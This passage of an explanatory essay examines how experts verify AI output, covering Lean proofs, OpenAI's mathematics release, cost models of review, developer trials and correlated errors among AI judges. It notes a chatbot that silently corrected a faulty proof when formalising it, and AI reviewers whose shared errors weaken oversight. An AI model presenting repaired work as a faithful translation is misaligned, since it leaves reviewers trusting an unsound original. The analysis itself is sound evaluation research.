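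The second problem concerned Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI said in October that a model had proved part of it. Five outside physicists convened by the company checked the Lean statement and said they were satisfied that it matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. They could approve the theorem without understanding the argument because Lean's kernel had checked it.

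The written proof is a separate object, and a Lean certificate does not vouch for it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. Take the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

The researchers gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The claim is true because its left side equals (x + 1)(x − 1)², but the proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

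Bastounis and colleagues found a more technical mismatch between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of another function. The Lean version uses five, so it is weaker and does not establish the estimate as written. They do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

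Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Their result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one paper with its code, but the comparison takes time that the certificate seemed to save.

Formalising a proof can also be a large project. Epoch AI reports that an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. AI systems can now write much of this code, which makes formal checking practical for results that would never have been worth the human labour.

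Lean also does not check whether a correct theorem is new or worth having. In 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The website he relied on had listed them as open only because the mathematician who runs it did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing research. Lean's kernel would have accepted formal proofs of all ten results without revealing that they were already known.

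### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them after the company gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, so a specialist can need far longer to check them than the model took to produce them.

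Only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's mathematics release have been formally checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a warning from the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

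The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of its error rate. Nobody could have read most of the manuscripts closely in a day, and some revisions only clarified hypotheses or updated a citation.

Confirmations by people who have read the proofs are harder to find. The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. The proof has a Lean certificate, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" it was a proof. He added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked a chatbot to state two of the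 paper's key claims, it had to assemble them from passages scattered throughout the text.

The certificates do not always cover everything a paper claims. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) used AI to survey 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems are famous, and recorded a Lean label for the headline result in 19. The paper on the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, claims both a symmetric and a general case, but the label covers only the symmetric one. Xie did not run any of the Lean code, and the release's catalogue lists the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked".

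Mathematicians' opinions of the remaining manuscripts are mostly predictions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In the same article, Alex Townsend of Cornell says OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have given readers the manuscripts that took the least work to check, while the company did more of the checking on the rest.

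Poor writing makes review take more effort. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal editor. A reviewer who cannot follow a proof can reject it without learning whether it is correct.

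### A cost model

A small model can show when a draft saves time. Let P be the time the expert needs to do the task alone, g the time to obtain a draft and r the time to review it. Let a be the chance that the draft is sound and m the chance that the reviewer misses a fault when there is one. F is the time to redo a faulty draft, and L is the loss from a miss, expressed in the same units of time. The expected cost of using the draft is

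g + r + (1 − a)(1 − m)F + (1 − a)mL.

The first two terms, for the draft and the review, always apply. The third covers faulty drafts that the reviewer catches and redoes, and the fourth covers faulty drafts that the reviewer misses.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lawyer needs an hour to write a short memo. An AI draft takes 5 minutes to obtain and 20 to review. 40% of drafts are faulty, the lawyer misses 30% of the faulty ones, and redoing a draft takes the full hour. Obtaining, reviewing and, where necessary, redoing the draft then takes an average of 5 + 20 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 60 = 41.8 minutes. The chance of a missed fault is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so if the harm from a miss is equivalent to L minutes of work, the expected total is 41.8 + 0.12L minutes. If misses do no harm, the draft saves 18.2 minutes on average. The saving disappears once L reaches 18.2 ÷ 0.12, or about 152 minutes.

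The lawyer could also accept every draft unread, for a total of 5 minutes plus 0.4L, since every fault gets through. This total is lower than that of careful review when the loss from a miss is below about 131 minutes. Above 152 minutes, writing the memo oneself has the lowest total. With these figures, careful review therefore takes the least time overall only when the loss is between 131 and 152 minutes. Someone who does not personally bear that loss has even less reason to read the draft.

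Changing one or two of the figures moves the range a good deal:

| Case | Cost of using and reviewing the draft, in minutes | Reviewing beats accepting unread if L is above | Reviewing beats doing the work if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 41.8 + 0.12L | 131 | 152 |
| Review takes 10 minutes | 31.8 + 0.12L | 96 | 235 |
| A faulty draft takes 20 minutes to repair | 30.6 + 0.12L | 91 | 245 |
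| Reviewer also rejects and redoes 10% of sound drafts | 45.4 + 0.12L | 144 | 122 |
| 90% of drafts are sound | 29.2 + 0.03L | 346 | 1,027 |
| 90% are sound, but reviewer misses 60% of faults | 27.4 + 0.06L | 560 | 543 |

The range is empty in the fourth and sixth rows, so review is never the cheapest choice there. The fourth row includes false alarms, which the basic formula leaves out. The third row shows how much it helps if the expert can repair a draft instead of starting again.

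The last row matters because better drafts may contain faults that are harder to see. Zhou and colleagues tested this by using 15 language models to solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and to check the solutions. The checkers caught substantially fewer of the errors that stronger models made. They were also better at recognising correct answers to easy problems than to hard ones. Because the checkers were machines, the result is only suggestive for people, but it is a reason not to assume that m stays fixed while a improves.

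L is also an average over all missed faults. If most of them waste ten minutes and one in a thousand leads to a lawsuit, the lawsuit may account for nearly all of L. An expert who has never seen such a lawsuit could easily leave it out of the estimate.

The comparison with doing the work alone assumes that the lawyer's own memos are free of such faults. If 5% of them had an equally serious fault, including those written to replace rejected drafts, writing the memo would take 60 minutes plus an expected loss of 0.05L, while using the draft would take 41.8 minutes plus 0.134L. The break-even value of L would rise from 152 minutes to about 217. If one in six of the lawyer's own memos were faulty, both methods would produce the same share of faulty memos, and using the draft would save 18.2 minutes however serious the faults were. If the lawyer were even less reliable, the advantage of using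 the draft would grow as the faults became more serious. An organisation therefore needs to know its experts' own error rate to judge whether reviewing drafts is better than having experts do the work themselves.

### Estimates from office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) applies much the same reasoning to professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied the tasks, and other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. On average, experts took about 404 minutes to do a task and about 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt.

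GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was about 90 times faster than the experts, counting only the model's working time. Its work matched or beat the expert's about 39% of the time. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if it falls short. The expected time is 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing the task, or about 360 minutes in total. The expert is then only 1.12 times as fast as when working without the model. The older GPT-4o succeeded about 12.5% of the time, and by the same calculation it would make the expert slower.

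With these times, trying the model once saves time on average only if its chance of success is above about 28%. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. If the time to obtain and review an attempt had stayed the same, the expected time would fall to about 231 minutes, nearly half of it spent on review.

The GDPval calculation assumes that the reviewer always recognises inadequate work, so it has no equivalent of m or L. This makes the model look more useful than it would be in practice. The calculation also assumes that the expert redoes a failed attempt completely, which makes the model look less useful because a repair may be much quicker.

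### METR's developer trials

The best-known trial of actual working time found that AI slowed experienced developers down. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

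In the model's terms, these developers had a low P, because they already knew the code, and a low a, because they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Review took only about 9% of their time on the tasks where they could use AI, but they also spent time writing prompts and waiting for replies, which the model counts under g. Their estimates differed from the measured times, so the figures people put into such a model may also be wrong. An expert who misjudges P or r can think AI is saving time when it isn't.

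The 19% figure applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a larger experiment that August and reported on it in February 2026. Among developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

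METR thought the true savings were probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial did not measure the largest savings. METR called the new data weak evidence about the size of the effect and began redesigning the experiment.

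## How does an expert choose among many drafts or settle a disagreement?

An expert who can get one draft in a few minutes can usually get ten in little more time and keep the best. The quality of the draft they keep depends heavily on how well they can judge the drafts. Judgment also matters when two opinions conflict, for instance when one AI system rejects what another wrote. The expert then has to decide how much weight to give each opinion and whether both could be wrong.

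### Better judgment or more drafts

Suppose the quality of drafts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the expert's ratings have a correlation r with true quality. If r is 1 the ratings rank the drafts perfectly, and if r is 0 they are worthless. When the relation is linear, a draft that the expert rates z standard deviations above average is, on average, r × z standard deviations above average in true quality. The best-rated of n drafts therefore has an expected true quality of

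r × m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of drafts | m_n | True quality of the chosen draft, r = 0.5 | True quality of the chosen draft, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.01 |

An expert with an r of 0.8 gets about as much from ten drafts as an expert with an r of 0.5 gets from a hundred. At three minutes per draft, the better judge needs half an hour and the other needs five hours.

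Writing about product development, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) similarly argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most innovating organisations would prefer 20 bad ideas and one outstanding one to 21 good ones, because they can throw the bad ones away. In their account, the result depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, how much the quality varies and how well people can tell good ideas from bad. Wide variation in quality is therefore useful only if someone can recognise the outstanding idea.

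### Drafts that resemble one another

The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, but drafts from one model share patterns and often errors. If their quality has a correlation of 0.75 and the expert's rating errors stay as large as before, the expert who started with an r of 0.5 gets a best-rated draft out of ten that is only 0.21 standard deviations above average, down from 0.77. Rating a hundred of these drafts raises the gain to 0.35, which is still less than the gain from three independent drafts.

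Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared GPT-4's ideas with students' ideas for products that would sell to college students for under $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy the AI's products on average, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%, but they were also more alike. Pooling ideas from several companies' models restored some of the diversity, as did giving the model different personas or design constraints. Doshi and Hauser similarly found in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* that readers rated stories as more creative when writers took ideas from AI, but these stories were more alike than those people wrote alone.

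When drafts are very similar, even an expert has little basis for choosing among them. In *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025), 50 professional artists and 50 laypeople wrote prompts for an image generator and then picked one of four results. The artists wrote slightly better prompts but chose no better than the laypeople. The four images were usually near-copies of one another, with an average similarity above 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. Software judged the choices by comparing each image with a reference picture, so the artists may have noticed differences that the software did not measure.

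*Is It the Agent or the Retry?* (2026) reports a test in which choosing among drafts often made no difference. An image generator made four attempts at each of 2,000 prompts, and software accepted or rejected each image. All four attempts failed for 19.6% of the prompts, and all four passed for 48% of the rest. About 77% of the benefit of choosing came from prompts where only a quarter to a half of the attempts passed, which made up 27% of the data. If every draft has the same fault, comparing them won't help, and the expert needs a new prompt or a different source.

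### Why the favourite disappoints

The best-rated draft is, on average, worse than its rating suggests. A draft usually comes top partly because it is good and partly because the expert overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this the optimizer's curse. It happens even if the expert is no more likely to overrate a draft than to underrate it.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. The gap narrows if one option really is better. With true values one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.

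The problem gets worse with more drafts. Suppose each rating is the draft's true quality plus a random error, and r, the correlation between rating and true quality, is 0.5. On average, the best-rated of ten drafts is rated 3.08 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but its true quality is only 0.77 above. With a hundred drafts, the figures are 5.02 and 1.25. Statisticians correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions two papers that do so with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. In this example, the right correction is to multiply each rating's distance from the average by r², or 0.25.

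If all the ratings are equally reliable, the correction does not change the ranking, so the favourite is still the best choice, though the expert should not expect too much of it. A colleague who rates only the favourite, without knowing the first rating, will not have the same upward bias, because that colleague's errors did not affect which draft was chosen.

A fresh rating does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out research ideas that either people or an AI had proposed. The AI's ideas lost more of their initial score than the human ideas after reviewers saw the finished projects. Reviewers seem to have been too generous to the AI's proposals at first. It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up better. They scored significantly higher on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but not if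 each of the 43 ideas counts once.

### How well do people pick?

Psychologists were studying how people choose among ideas long before language models, with discouraging results. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe note in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection* that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, but earlier research found no link between the number of ideas and the quality of those selected. In the experiment in *Creativity*, participants each came up with six ideas and picked the one they thought most creative. Their picks were no more creative than their average idea. Other people choosing from the same six did no better, so attachment to one's own work was not the main problem.

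In the formula, that result means an r of about zero for creativity. But people may be choosing on other grounds. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of this research, reports that they prefer feasible ideas to original ones. Someone who is good at recognising what will work can look like a poor judge if researchers score only creativity.

Experienced professionals pick the best of several ideas more often than chance would. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a field experiment in which 791 Procter & Gamble employees worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each person or pair wrote down five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the idea that evaluators rated highest about 50% of the time, and people with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. The evaluators' scores must contain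 some error, so even a perfect judge would not have matched them every time.

The participants with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five of theirs tended to be better. The researchers suggest that the AI's praise made people less critical, or that people understood ideas less well when they had not fully worked them out themselves, but the experiment tested neither explanation. *When working closely with AI backfires*, by researchers at Kozminski University, also reports that people who worked very closely with AI became worse at choosing ideas.

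Polished writing may also lead evaluators to choose badly. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that they mistake fluency for quality, and recommends having a model rewrite every proposal in the same style before scoring. Terwiesch and colleagues tested a similar approach by having AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. Potential customers were no keener to buy the products, so polish does not explain the AI's advantage in that study. Polish could matter more in a legal memo or a strategy paper, where readers often treat clear writing as a sign of competence.

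The way software presents the options may also affect the choice. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people grids of eight posters, ranging from sparse to busy, and asked which they liked most. People chose one of the two middle designs 56% of the time, against 25% by chance. Chen and Jiao report that this preference was weaker, at 34%, when the posters were more alike, but that comparison is doubtful because those grids had four posters at the middle position and the researchers counted only two. The posters were hand-made, and nobody measured their quality, so the middle ones may have been the best.

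### When the expert and the machine disagree

In a typical experiment on advice, a participant estimates a quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Psychologists then calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

An engineer who expects a repair to take 10 days, sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 13 has moved 30% of the way toward the AI's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. In experiments on taking advice, people typically move less than halfway, even when the adviser is as accurate as they are. The usual explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. People also tend to overrate their own judgment. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people discount advice from machines more than advice from humans.

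Discounting advice does little harm if the adviser is no better than the expert. Suppose their errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the two estimates reduces the error to 0.71, and giving the advice a weight of only 0.3 reduces it to 0.76. But if the adviser's errors are half as large, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the error to 0.45, compared with 0.72 at a weight of 0.3.

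Reviewing a draft differs from these experiments in two ways. The expert often sees the machine's answer before forming their own, and many disagreements have no halfway point. The patient with the sore knee either takes ibuprofen or doesn't. If an expert is right about yes-or-no questions 90% of the time and a machine 80%, and their errors are independent, the expert is right in 69% of their disagreements. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the expert is right in only 32% of them.

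Those percentages are a starting point for an expert who knows nothing else about the case. The physician in the ibuprofen example knows about a kidney test that the model never received, which is a good reason to overrule the model however accurate it usually is. If the model instead cites a test result that the physician overlooked, the physician should probably defer to the model.

### Bringing in a third reader

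Medicine has a standard way to settle disagreements between experts. In some breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if they disagree, a third decides. The pediatricians who judged GPT-4's replies to teenagers and their parents used much the same method.

Suppose all three readers are right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. The first two agree on the right answer in 81% of cases, agree on the wrong one in 1% and disagree in the other 18%. The third reader settles 90% of the disagreements correctly, so the final answer is right 97.2% of the time. The procedure is efficient because the third reader reviews only the disagreements, but it can't catch the 1% of cases where the first two make the same mistake.

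The third reader also has to be independent, because someone who knows which colleague said what may side with the more senior one. Hiding the names avoids that and still lets the third reader see each side's reasons.

### When two models agree

An organisation could use two AI models as the first two readers and ask an expert to decide when they disagree. How well this works depends on how often the models make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, and also when they were accurate, even if they came from different companies.

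Several researchers have since measured this for panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For *SynthAVE* (2026), researchers used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. All of them used the same formula to estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the effective number is

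n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier and open-weight models together | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

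The effective number does not measure how often a panel is right. The three frontier models in the table reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel, because each of them was so accurate. A panel may also do little better than its best member, or worse. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on one dataset, where the best single model scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on another, where the best single model scored 84.2%. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, beat each of its judges.

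Even an answer that every model gives can be wrong. All nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were counted as wrong because they differed from the majority of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed widely themselves. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found a question with ten possible answers on which all 37 models chose the same wrong one. On some questions like that, the official answer may be wrong and the models right.

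Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as in the frontier panel. When they agree, they are right 93.4% of the time, compared with 98.8% if their errors were independent. They disagree in about 8% of cases, so an expert who reviews only the disagreements has less work than with independent models. But both models are wrong in 6% of cases, which the expert never sees. If the expert is right on 90% of the disagreements, the final answer is right about 93% of the time, compared with 97.2% for independent models.

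A weaker model can be as useful for a second opinion as another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and a weak one 66%, they are right about 93% of the time when they agree, much the same as the two strong models. But they disagree in 35% of cases, so the expert has far more disagreements to settle.

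Using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for question difficulty hardly changed this. Some pairs share far fewer errors than others, though. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that, when at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time across four pairs. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the models on a small set of examples with trusted answers to see how accurate each one is and which mistakes they share.

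### When an AI reviewer rejects an AI author's work

An AI reviewer's verdict on another model's work is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because it counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the key. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key was mistaken. An older or cheaper AI reviewer may therefore reject the best work most often.

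The test was harsher than most real reviews, because the marker only compared answers. A reviewer that reads the author's reasoning may change its conclusion. It can also give reasons an expert can check, such as an input that makes a program crash or a page in a cited case that contradicts the memo. The expert can then run the program or read the page instead of guessing which model is more reliable.

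## What knowledge and skills does sound judgment of machine output need?

Running a program or looking up a cited page helps only if the reviewer can tell a good result from a bad one. Education researchers call this ability evaluative judgement. *Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and other people's. The paper recommends that universities develop this ability deliberately, for example through peer assessment and the study of good examples, so that graduates can improve their work without a teacher. *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence* (Bearman, Tai and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to students who will have to judge AI output every day.

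Sound judgment requires understanding what counts as quality and being able to judge a particular piece of work, according to RMIT's *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output*. Both depend on deep knowledge of the discipline. *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of how undergraduates judged writing produced with and without AI, describes a disconnect between structural and conceptual knowledge. For instance, a student might be able to check that an essay has a thesis and a conclusion but not whether its argument works.

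### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewers knew the subject unusually well. The team gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and access to the web, but not the original paper. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. On the conference's six-point scale, one of the agents' papers scored 2 (reject) and the other scored 1 (strong reject).

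The paper that scored 2 was about the "personas" of language models, or their stable patterns of behavior. The agent trained models further on text that was formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious or technical, then studied how the training changed the numbers inside them. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the paper.

The other paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound when new data made such a model less accurate, but not when the data had changed harmlessly. The alarm was supposed to use the model's internal workings. The agent tried several internal signals without success, concluded that none would help, and proposed a method that uses only the model's predictions. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the paper.

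| Paper | The reviewer's objection | What helps someone see it |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting typical words | Knowing how a measure can become circular |
| Personas | There was no comparison with a model trained on ordinary instructions | Knowing which controls such a study needs |
| Personas | Small, home-made training sets probably explain why no harmful behaviour appeared | Knowing that this behaviour is hard to produce at all |
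| Alarm | A few signals failed, so the paper concluded that none could work | Ordinary logic |
| Alarm | The proposed method was either the same as one published method or a part of another | Knowing the earlier papers in detail |
| Alarm | The agent compared its method with its own version of a rival program | Knowing that the rival's code was public |

A careful general reader could have caught the faulty logic, and anyone would have noticed the dense prose that both reviewers complained about. The other objections required more background. Nguyen knew from his own work in the field that the internal signals do not help, so he recognised that the agent's experiments had produced the expected results but did not support its conclusion. A reviewer without that knowledge might have rerun the experiments, got the same numbers and approved the paper.

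Africa's knowledge also helped him recognize a valuable result. Other research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent found that training on the style of such answers alone did not have this effect. Africa considered the finding significant only because it contradicted what researchers expected. A reader without that background could easily have thought the experiment had found nothing.

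The human reviewers differed from the agents' own AI reviewing program mainly in knowing which faults were fatal. The program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and its final reviews named many of the same faults, including the hand-picked traits. But it listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

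Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Africa said that the agent had missed the point of his team's paper, though he said he would leave this comment out of a real review. The comment could reflect insight or attachment to his own approach. Kirgis and colleagues did not ask non-specialists to review the papers, so it is an inference that such reviewers would have missed more.

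### Knowledge of the subject and of the situation

A reviewer who knows the subject can check a draft against that knowledge, even when it is hard to put into words. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that an infant had a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers' questions about specific incidents brought out a range of signs, some missing from the medical literature and a few the opposite of those in adults. If an AI system drafted an infection guide for a neonatal ward based on the signs seen in adults, a physician who treats only adults might find nothing wrong with it.

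Some machine advice has no source to look up. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine a senior engineer who can check an AI assistant's factual claims against documentation but cannot tell whether its advice on software design comes from expert practice or outdated habits. They see this as a fundamental gap in how people verify AI. But she may not need to know where the advice came from if she knows enough to judge whether it suits the program she is working on.

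She also needs local knowledge for that, meaning facts about the particular case that the machine never received, such as the kidney test in the ibuprofen example. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes an accountant it calls Maya, who used ChatGPT to build a revenue dashboard for a restaurant chain. She found that it could write code but could not tell her when her company's database needed a different approach. A financial controller in Mexico City, whom she met through a WhatsApp group, helped her work out how to structure the data.

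Local knowledge can also be about people. Rousse and Scapini also describe a construction manager who saw a language model draft a response to a coordination problem in seconds and refused to use it, saying "That's not my voice." They present this as a threat to his identity as an expert, and it may have been. After fifteen years in the job, he also knew how the recipients would react to a message that did not sound like him, which was information the model lacked. Someone less senior may have the best local knowledge. For example, a junior nurse who has been with a patient all night may spot an error in a drafted summary that a visiting specialist would accept.

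### A standard the reviewer can apply and defend

Experts often apply their own standards inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein recount a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used personality-test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of each clinician's judgments, estimating the weight the clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. A model adds no knowledge, but it applies the same weights every time. Kahneman and Klein conclude that inconsistency makes people's judgments substantially less accurate. A reviewer might therefore improve just by applying the same criteria consistently.

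Experts also disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. One specialist's verdict on a borderline draft is therefore weak evidence of its quality, though specialists should disagree less often about work as poor as the agents' two papers.

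A reviewer who can explain a judgment lets others check it. Elliot Eisner, who wrote about education and the arts, distinguished connoisseurship, the ability to perceive fine differences in quality, from criticism, the ability to make those differences visible to others. An editor who feels that a sentence in a translated contract is wrong is using connoisseurship. If the editor can also explain that the machine has turned an obligation into a permission, a colleague can compare the two texts, and the translator can look for the same fault elsewhere. Nguyen did much the same when he reviewed research. He pointed out that the main text and the appendix described different methods, asked which had produced the results, and said what kind of answer would change his score.

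A standard should also cover whether the work is worth having. In his blog post *Creation is trivial. Evaluation is not*, Michael Rowe says AI is making it easy to make and select content. He distinguishes this from taste, by which he means judgment about what ought to exist. He mentions university staff who use AI both to write reports and to read them, and thinks they should ask whether anyone needs the reports. A reviewer who checks only for accuracy could approve reports that nobody needs.

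### How the machine fails and what it leaves out

Maya learned that ChatGPT sometimes gave her figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for specific days, so she could check the dates first without having to understand why the model made the mistake. *Student Evaluative Judgements of Writing and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar argument from Bearman and Ajjawi that graduates need to learn to work and make judgments around "black boxes" rather than explain them.

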